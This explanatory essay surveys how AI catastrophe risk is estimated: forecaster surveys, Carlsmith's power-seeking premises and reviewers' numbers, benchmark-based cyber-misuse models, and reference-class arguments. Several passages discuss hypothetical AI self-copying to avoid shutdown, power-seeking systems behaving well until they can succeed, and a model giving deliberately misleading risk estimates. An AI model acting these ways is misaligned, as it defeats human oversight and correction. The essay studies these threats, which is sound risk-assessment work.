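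Most of the disagreement between the two sides was not about the next few years. The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. The concerned group would worry less if several more years of progress produced no such abilities.

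The larger differences were about the long term. Both groups thought AI would very probably exceed human performance in almost all economically important areas by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They differed on four later steps:

- how long it will take AI to become far more capable than humans at everything that matters
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
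- whether killing every human would still be difficult for such a system
- how well society will respond to the danger

The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their probabilities of a severely bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. This suggests that much of the dispute is about timing. But the thousand-year question also covered less extreme outcomes, including a large fall in population and very low well-being. The study can't show how much of the agreement came from the longer period and how much from including these outcomes.

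The last explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents when humans arrived, and was more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. One commenter thought this willingness might follow from the group's position, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. That is a good general rule, but it favours the sceptics only if slow change is the right precedent, which was part of the disagreement.

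### Very small probabilities

People find it hard to say whether something has a 1% chance or a 0.001% chance, although the expected cost differs a thousandfold, and the format of the question can change their answer. The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public, who gave extinction caused by AI a median probability of a few per cent. When the organisers instead asked for odds of one in some number, and listed other unlikely events for comparison, the median fell to less than one in a million. The second answer isn't necessarily better, because a list of rare events may pull answers down and a scale from 0 to 100 may pull them up.

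The Delphi study's format may have had a similar effect. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points between five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who thought in whole points and believed the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% had to enter either 0% or 1%, which is ten times too high. Experts may also have been tempted to put a few points in each of the five levels. This may partly explain why even the least worrying of the 24 risks had a mean estimate of at least 5% for catastrophe.

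Respondents can also give inconsistent answers about likely events. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When they were asked about AI being able to automate every occupation, the date for the same odds was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart. AI Impacts could not fully explain the difference. If wording can change forecast dates this much, it can probably change estimates of the probability of extinction too.

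Polls that offer words instead of numbers avoid the problem of small probabilities but can't produce an expected cost, because someone who considers an outcome very plausible might give it a 5% chance or a 60% chance. In September 2026, the polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that an average of 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 26% called the risk moderate. In October, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30% found this very plausible and 8% not at all plausible.

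### Who answers

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% responded. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the median estimate of 10% is too high. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. Some of these researchers know more about the newest systems than anyone outside the companies. But they may also have joined a company, or its safety team, because of what they already believed about AI, so including more of them would not necessarily make the sample less biased.

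Saeri and colleagues let people nominate themselves for the Delphi study and asked each expert to rate only the risks in their area of expertise. They acknowledge that this could have raised the estimates, since people often specialise in a risk because it worries them. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

Low response rates don't affect surveys of AI models, but the models' answers aren't independent. The middle 90% of the 241 models in Kauk's study gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written, adjusted by developers' training, and may therefore suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

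The models can't all have taken the 10% median from the latest AI Impacts survey, because half of them were released before March 2026 and the survey was published six months after that. But that number was already common in discussions of AI risk. Estimates rose with the price of the model, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. More capable models may assess the danger better, or their estimates may only reflect more of the writing about it. Letting the models reason longer hardly changed their best estimates but raised the upper end of their stated ranges.

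The four models in the Automated AI Risk Outlook differed more. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 6%, so the other two must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the four were well above the panel experts' 2%. One possible reason is that the models made their forecasts in September, while the panel's survey closed in June, before a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked into another company that summer, as described in the Los Angeles Times. The panel and the models also answered similar but not identical questions.

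### Whether a good forecasting record helps

The institute argues for using AI models on the grounds that they are accurate. In July 2026 one of them matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. But a test that can score answers within months has to use questions about the near future, whether it is testing models or people.

In 2025 the institute scored the tournament forecasts whose outcomes were known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasters who did better on the short-range questions did not give consistently higher or lower probabilities of catastrophe.

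The results weaken the argument that the low estimates are more credible because superforecasters predict better than experts. They also give some reason to raise a forecast that was low because the forecaster expected slow progress. They give less reason to raise one that was low mainly because the forecaster thought even very capable AI would have difficulty killing everyone, since that forecaster could be wrong about the mathematics olympiad and still be right about extinction.

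Scores on ordinary questions are also weak evidence of anyone's skill at forecasting rare events. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. A single mistake on an even-odds question would outweigh that difference. The institute would need several hundred independent questions that a forecaster puts at 1% to tell whether such events happen 1% of the time or 0.1% of the time. The extinction question can be scored only once, and only if humanity survives.

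## Building an AI risk estimate from a chain of causes

Most forecasters in those surveys gave one number for the whole catastrophe. They could instead have split it into steps that all have to happen, estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

P(catastrophe) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all earlier steps).

The formula is exact if the probabilities are right, and anyone who disagrees with the answer can look for the step they dispute. But small differences in each step's probability build up quickly. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7% overall, while six steps at 80% give 26%.

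### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have, whether or not it kills anyone.

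His argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to pursue objectives. And they have "strategic awareness", an accurate understanding of what they could do with more power over people.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
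|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
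| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first number is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the paper. He gave the second premise a probability of 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many tasks, though collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the same work.

He was less sure about the third premise. Developers choose systems by their measured behaviour and don't directly control the systems' objectives, so he expected a system that would never seek power to be very hard to build. However, a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. Developers can also limit what it can do, and they had fifty years to learn how.

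The fifth premise depends on whether people can correct failures. Early failures might serve as warnings. But some systems might behave well until they had a good chance of success, and developers who skipped expensive precautions could outcompete those who took them. The 5% doubt about the last premise allows for the possibility that AI systems would create a good future without human control.

The running totals also give information about severity that a single probability of catastrophe would leave out. They imply a 14% chance of a failure that costs over $1 trillion and a 5.4% chance of one that ends in permanent loss of control, which leaves about an 8% chance of a very costly failure that people manage to stop.

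In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note on the change gives only the new total, but modest revisions to his premises' probabilities would be enough to reach it. For example, raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%. A change of mind about AI progress alone would almost be enough, since someone who is certain of the first two premises and keeps his other four numbers gets 9.9%. That person should probably also raise the third probability, because developers would have less time to learn how to control such systems if they arrived early.

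### Why the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews of the argument with the reviewers' own probabilities. Their totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. These are the numbers from Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, and the philosopher David Thorstad:

| Premise | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
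|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 30% | 77% | 75% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Difficulty of avoiding power-seeking | 15% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. Damage over $1 trillion | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 30% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 75% | 98% | 98% |
| Product | 0.4% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Reviewer's stated total | 0.4% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's products differ by a factor of more than 100, although they never differ by more than a factor of five on any premise, so no single argument would close the gap. Thorstad's product is low mostly because of premises 3 and 5. If he had given each the original 40%, his product would have been 0.7%, about 32,000 times higher.

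Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges an idea behind the argument, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He argues that concern about power-seeking AI depends on a strong version of this thesis, and that none of its leading defences establishes one. If he is right, forecasters have one less reason to give the third and fourth premises high probabilities. But a premise can be likely without being established, so justifying a probability as low as 0.1% requires a further argument that power-seeking is rare or easy to prevent.

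### Whether splitting makes the answer too low

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes almost anything look unlikely, a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called the "multiple-stage fallacy". The most serious version of this criticism is that each probability should assume all earlier steps have happened, but people find it hard to imagine that and revise their other beliefs accordingly.

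Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 30% chance. The chance that all six happen is the average of 0.9^6 and 0.3^6, or 27%. Each step considered alone has a 60% chance, but multiplying six of these gives 4.7%, which underestimates the risk almost sixfold. This is because each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, so the conditional probabilities should rise from 60% for the first step to 90% for the last.

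The number of steps can also affect the estimate. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* pointed out that anyone can invent extra conditions, such as the universe not being destroyed first. If a forecaster is too modest to give any of them a probability above 99%, ten such conditions lower the estimate by about 10%.

A chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. Developers might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* quotes him as saying he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such routes. Kokotajlo's stated total exceeds the product of his own probabilities by 21 percentage points,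 though he was also worried about the multiple-stage fallacy.

Reluctance to give probabilities near 100% lowers the estimated risk when forecasters ask what has to go wrong, and raises it when they ask what has to go right. Two reviewers, Nate Soares and Eli Lifland, thought the second question more natural. Suppose there are six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. The risk of catastrophe is 26% if catastrophe requires all six, and 74% if survival does.

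Carlsmith replies that a single overall guess can hide the same errors. A forecaster who makes one may forget how many conditions the conclusion depends on, and some events do require many things to happen. Carlsmith also restated the argument with fewer premises and in terms of things going well. But he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the original was unbiased.

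He also has two general doubts that point to a lower risk. The argument struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such predictions are usually wrong. Most of the people he discusses AI with are worried about it, which could have influenced him in ways he can't fully correct. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers. By contrast, the commenter who quoted his remark about other routes objected that 95% confidence in avoiding such a disaster was far too high.

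The chain is still more useful than a bare guess because it shows where a forecaster's beliefs conflict. Kokotajlo's 44% and 65% can both be right only if other routes add 21 percentage points. If he doesn't believe that, he should change one of his premises or his total.

### From a benchmark score to expected damage

The same approach is easier to test on harms with a record, such as cybercrime. AI companies mostly decide on precautions by testing what their models can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that a capability is only a source of risk, and that measuring it doesn't show how much harm to expect. To estimate the harm, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use four terms:

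expected damage a year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker a year × chance of success × damage per success.

The first three terms multiply to give the yearly rate λ, and the last is the mean severity E[X], so this is the usual expected-cost formula with the rate split into three factors.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine such models, for attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In one, moderately skilled criminals steal and encrypt a small company's data and demand a ransom.

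The modellers first estimate a baseline, which is the damage attackers would do without useful help from AI. They use incident data, mostly from before attackers widely adopted AI, along with case studies and advice from specialists. To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they split it into stages and multiply together the chances of getting through each one. They leave out a stage if failing at it wouldn't stop the attack.

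A specialist then reviews the baseline. To test this, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he disputed all three. That suggests he checked the numbers carefully, but one reviewer catching planted errors is limited evidence that the baselines are right.

The next input is a *benchmark*, a standard set of tasks for testing AI. The cyber models use Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The modellers rank the tasks by difficulty and select about five for each estimate. For Cybench, they measure difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. They then ask experts to suppose that one of these tasks is the hardest an AI can solve more than nine times in ten, and to estimate the chance that criminals using that AI would get through a given stage.

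The answers give points on a curve, and the modellers fill in the values between those points. Once they know an AI's score on the benchmark, they can read the new chance of success from the curve. They do the same for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

These hypothetical figures show how the changes combine:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 |
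| Attempts per attacker a year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 3% | 4.5% |
| Damage per success | $400,000 | $440,000 |
| Expected damage a year | $12 million | $35.6 million |

Expected damage nearly triples, even though no term rises by more than half. Successful attacks rise by 170%, from 30 to 81 a year, and each does 10% more damage. A test that measured only the chance of success would show a 50% increase.

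The curve's accuracy depends on the benchmark. Neither benchmark tests skill at deceiving people, which matters in many attacks, so experts have to guess it from performance on technical tasks. The benchmarks also go out of date as AIs improve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench, and Claude 4.5 solved about 60%. Once an AI can solve every task, further progress no longer changes the estimate, even if it helps attackers.

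### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues recruited nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI in one of the nine models. The study used a version of the Delphi method in which experts discuss their answers between rounds. For each input, the experts gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. A single model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

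The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the chances of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no fixed limit. They also disagreed more when the benchmark task was harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable AI.

To cover more models, the researchers also used *simulated experts*. They gave a language model five detailed profiles, such as a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them. For each profile, the language model analysed the benchmark task, made an estimate and checked it for overconfidence or excessive caution. They then averaged the five estimates.

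The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the humans', but they often estimated smaller increases in the other quantities and so a lower total risk. The gap grew as the tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues explain that the simulated experts doubted how much an AI that could solve every Cybench puzzle would help in real attacks. That doubt is reasonable, so the lower estimates aren't necessarily worse.

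The simulated experts were also more certain than the humans, which is harder to justify. Their agreement with each other is weak evidence, because five profiles of one language model probably share many of its errors. In an earlier test, the simulated estimates closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts, but this is limited support because nobody knows which group was more accurate.

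### What the simulated losses mean

The last step is a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every input from a distribution fitted to that expert's answers, and calculates the expected damage. The results form a distribution, which might show a 90% chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year.

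This distribution describes uncertainty about the average, not how much losses vary from year to year. If the modellers knew every rate and death toll in the two-disaster world exactly, the simulation would give 110,000 deaths every time, although no actual year there has that toll. A reader who mistook the simulated distribution for the range of yearly losses would conclude that large disasters were impossible.

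Murray and colleagues recognise that their method probably underestimates total risk when severity has a heavy tail, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately. The method is therefore better suited to frequent crimes than to catastrophes.

In seven of the nine cyber models, AI systems available at the time raised expected damage above the baseline. AI that could solve every benchmark task raised it significantly further. Higher success rates, more attackers, more attempts and greater damage all contributed. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

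Murray and colleagues deliberately chose scenarios in which they expected AI to make a difference, so the finding of seven out of nine doesn't mean that AI increases most kinds of cyber risk. They also assumed that all the attackers use AI fully and can get around its safeguards. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and publish them mainly so other experts can find where they disagree.

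### Looking for harms nobody has listed

The cyber models mostly cover attacks that criminals already carry out. Murray and colleagues think this is reasonable for a forecast of the next 12 months, because entirely new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total over that period. This reasoning is weaker for longer forecasts, or for catastrophes unlike anything on record.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, suggest a way to look for such harms. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has thought of. Forecasters who use only the first group make what Nassim Taleb calls the "Lucretius problem", the mistake of treating the worst event on record as the worst possible. *Dark speculation* is a procedure for moving events from the third group into the second:

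1. A team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including what caused it and what could have prevented it.
2. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, estimate its probability over a stated period and the losses if it happens.
3. The organisers combine these estimates with evidence from real events and publish the result.
4. The team writes another story, and the process repeats.

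The writers and underwriters work independently, which should make it harder for someone who has invented a vivid disaster to exaggerate its probability. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the process can also calm excessive fears, because a vague danger may look less likely once someone has to describe how it would happen.

The method has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. Under a federal programme, the government sends insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical attack and asks what it would cost them. This shows that underwriters can estimate losses from an event that has never happened, but not that they can estimate its probability, because the government asks mainly about losses.

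Detail makes a story's probability harder to interpret. An attack on a particular street corner on a particular morning has almost no chance of happening, but similar attacks might be much more likely, so the underwriters have to decide which range of events the story represents. If two stories cover some of the same events, adding their probabilities counts those events twice.

Forecasters can't show that their list of possible catastrophes is complete, however many stories they write. But even a rough estimate for an overlooked catastrophe is better than leaving it out, which treats its probability as zero.

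### Problems that remain

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. Malcolm Murray, who led the work on the cyber models, co-wrote the paper.

Most existing models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. The cyber models estimate each stage assuming the earlier ones succeeded, which helps, but they don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers. Suppose AI leads to either 50 attackers who each have a 2% chance of success or 150 who each have a 10% chance, and the two cases are equally likely. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance gives six successful attacks, but the true average is eight, because more people attack when they are more likely to succeed.

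Modelling the links between inputs is difficult because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten. If experts can't estimate the links, adding them may make a model look more accurate without improving it. Defenders also respond to attacks, so a model of one fixed sequence of events can soon be out of date.

The workshop participants suggested treating many current results as lower bounds because the models leave out many scenarios. In the cyber work, the categories of attacker, target and method produce 560 combinations, and the researchers modelled nine of them. Many of the others are implausible, but nobody has estimated how much risk the omitted combinations add. Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds useful for comparing precautions and much less useful for showing that a system is safe enough. The cyber results may not even be lower bounds,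 because overestimates in the nine models could exceed the risk left out.

Few experts know enough about both AI and the harm in question. The participants thought that superforecasters might replace experts for some estimates, but doubted that generalists could judge highly technical steps. Experts simulated by language models are cheap and plentiful, but using them is circular because the models are estimating the danger from systems like themselves. A more capable model might also give deliberately misleading answers.

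The hardest problem is that modellers have no outcomes to check their models against. Engineers can compare a flood model with flood records, but models of AI catastrophe are meant to help prevent the first one. Modellers can still test whether small changes to the inputs produce large changes in the result. They can also compare several models with different structures. Jackson and colleagues argue that a result is useful if the same precaution works best in all of them, even when their damage estimates differ. But models that rely on the same experts and benchmarks could give the same answer because they share the same mistakes.

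Forecasters can check a model more directly against common cybercrime. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures don't rise, the model needs revision. But estimates of cyber damage vary widely between sources, and investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. As more attackers adopt AI, estimating how much damage they would have done without it will also become harder.

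## Whether past events can say anything about AI catastrophe

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any published probability of AI catastrophe, because no past event or tested method supports one. They made the case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology:

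1. A government that restricts what people may do has to justify the restriction to them. If the justification includes a probability, the probability needs support too.
2. A forecaster can support a probability with a record of similar events, with a theory reliable enough to calculate from, or with a record of accurate forecasts.
3. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past event and no such theory, and no forecaster has shown skill at predicting anything like it.
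4. Governments should therefore not use the published probabilities to set policy.

The first premise is about political legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting the open release of AI models, which would burden companies and users now to reduce a speculative future risk. Those companies and users could reasonably ask where the probability of that risk came from. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to using the same forecasts in academic research or to help companies make their own decisions.

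Past events provide enough evidence to estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The course of AI, by contrast, depends on technological progress and governance, for which nobody has an equation. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even if they are right, nobody could infer from this whether people would lose control of it.

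Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that forecasters could prove their skill. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the better forecaster would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better Brier score. The number is so large because they assume the two answer different questions, which makes luck affect the scores far more than the difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%, and a tournament could be limited to such events, though skill at predicting other rare events might not extend to AI.

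### What they conceded in 2026

When Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in AI as Normal Technology in 2026, they added an introduction that limits its claim. They accept that forecasters don't mean to mislead and that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor kept their main conclusion because they consider the newest estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. They want policymakers to recognise that these probabilities, unlike almost all other numerical forecasts policymakers see, don't come from a validated method.

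That contrast is too strong, because nobody has validated the estimates for nuclear war or for extinction through an engineered pandemic either. In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments spend far too little on protection against pandemics and large cyberattacks, and they see nothing wrong with expected-cost reasoning about biological risk. They reject the same reasoning for AI extinction because they think it rests on speculation about causes, while the causes of a pandemic are well understood.

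But understanding a risk's causes doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate, as the widely differing estimates for influenza research show. The cost of prevention may be a better reason to treat pandemics and AI catastrophe differently. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which put the cost of adequate pandemic preparation at $1–2 per person a year in most countries. Spending that little is probably worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities. Halting AI development would be worthwhile at some of the published probabilities but not others, so the unreliability of the estimates matters much more.

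### Whether governments can do without a probability

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies to the original essay. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor have estimates of their own. They think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks. Hickman asks how large the increase is and what the range is.

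A government's decisions about precautions imply a probability of catastrophe even when nobody states one. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a $10 trillion loss. On cost alone, it is worth adopting if the chance of the loss is above 0.2%, so a government that turns it down is behaving as if the chance were lower. Without a stated probability, governments fall back on the default, which is usually to do nothing. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if forecasts are too uncertain to justify restrictions, they are also too uncertain to show that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader concluded that governments should check that their policies would still help if the risk were high.

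Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to limit people's freedom, so they discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk and deliberately leave out why they might underestimate it. Placing the burden there is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. It also doesn't help anyone decide on precautions that restrict nobody, such as public spending on safety research.

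Another reader raised the harder problem that AI has no baseline for judging precautions. To find out whether a precaution is worth having, a forecaster needs to know the risk without it. For asteroids, that is the risk if nobody tries to deflect them. But AI companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. A forecaster can still compare two policies, as the Delphi study did by collecting estimates of each risk with and without further measures, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

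Hickman mainly argues that putting numbers on beliefs lets people compare and revise them. In her example, one person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both consider an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The optimist gives the attack a 1% chance and, if it happened, would raise the estimated risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The pessimist gives the attack an 80% chance and would raise the estimated risk of catastrophe only to 10.2%.

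The optimist's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance that it leads to catastrophe give a risk of one in 100,000 from this attack alone, which is ten times the optimist's estimate of the total risk. In a way, the error supports Hickman, because nobody could have found it if the optimist had only said "very unlikely".

She also describes how Metaculus forecasters predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before it began, while commentators were still contradicting one another. However, those forecasters could watch troops gather on the border. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that hardly any evidence of that kind exists for extinction from AI.

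Writers disagree less about whether a one-off event can have a probability at all. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of evidence behind it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin known to be biased in an unknown direction. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him and object only to using such probabilities in policy. A political scientist in *We're all going to die?* similarly accepts the percentages as long as everyone treats them as degrees of confidence and not like lottery odds.

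Alexander adds that someone who knew nothing about AI should give a 50% chance that it destroys the world. That figure depends on how the person divides the possibilities. Someone equally ignorant about three outcomes, such as extinction, survival without control and survival with control, would give each a third. But Alexander points out that nobody is that ignorant. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. To estimate how much more likely, a forecaster has to decide what AI resembles.

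### Earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they argue against treating it as something like a separate species. No technology has yet killed a tenth of humanity, so this reference class suggests a low risk. How low depends on how many technologies the forecaster counts. With no catastrophes in n cases, Laplace's rule gives 1/(n + 2). These counts are only illustrative:

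| Technologies counted | Cases | Chance that the next one causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All important inventions | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Those that transformed the whole economy | 20 | 4.5% |
| Those that could kill a large share of humanity | 2 | 25% |

None of the classes contains a catastrophe, so the estimate for each class depends only on its number of cases. The last class, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, is the most relevant if AI could kill that many people. But two cases provide almost no evidence, so its 25% estimate comes mostly from Laplace's uniform prior.

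Nuclear weapons may also be a poor guide to AI. *We're all going to die?*, by a political scientist, expresses doubt that nuclear theory applies, because much of that theory is about deterrence. Deterrence requires the ability to hurt an opponent, and it isn't clear that anyone could deter an AI.

### Failed predictions of doom

Another possible reference class is past predictions of catastrophe. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal by two writers who have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment, argues that the debate about AI shows the same habits. In their experience, new risks usually turn out to be much like old ones, and the remedies are less drastic than either the alarmists or their critics expect.

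Forecasters who work from trends don't count how many predictions of catastrophe failed, and such a count would be hard to interpret. Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but if one had come true, nobody would be here to count it. Thomas argues that humanity's long survival is still evidence of low danger, but advanced AI wasn't among the dangers people survived.

Warnings of smaller catastrophes have sometimes come true. The 2019 report that estimated the cost of pandemic preparation also warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and COVID-19 appeared within months. A forecaster who counts only warnings from specialists will find that a larger share came true than one who also counts religious prophecies. Neither record would show whether the warnings of worried AI researchers are closer in reliability to those of epidemiologists or those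 of prophets.

### Species displaced by more capable ones

The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration started from the class of large mammals that died out when humans arrived. This class gives by far the highest probability of the three.

Steven Pinker, who argued that violence has declined, objects that intelligence isn't a single quantity that anyone can extrapolate from animals to humans and on to AI. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander answers that a rough ranking of intelligence is enough. "Size" can mean height, weight or volume, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. He also cites a finding that one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on a wide range of tests.

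Alexander's reply is convincing on whether AI could become more capable than people overall, but a more capable species does not always displace others. Humans wiped out animals that they hunted or whose land they took, while dogs, wheat and rats multiplied. Mammoths also could not influence how humans developed, whereas companies choose how to train their AI systems and can withdraw them. This comparison therefore supports a high probability of catastrophe only for someone who already believes that AI would compete with people and that developers would fail to prevent it. Carlsmith's reviewers differed most on premises close to these.

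### Why the choice of class is most of the disagreement

Suppose two people agree that earlier technologies imply a 0.1% risk and displaced species imply 50%. They can combine the two by weighting each according to how likely it is to be the right comparison:

| Weight on displaced species | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 5.1% |
| 40% | 20% |

The top and bottom rows match the medians of the sceptical and concerned groups in the adversarial collaboration. The participants didn't calculate their answers this way, but the example shows that people can agree on everything that happened in both classes and still give answers that differ by a factor of 167. More research on the history of electricity or the extinction of mammoths would not bring their answers much closer.

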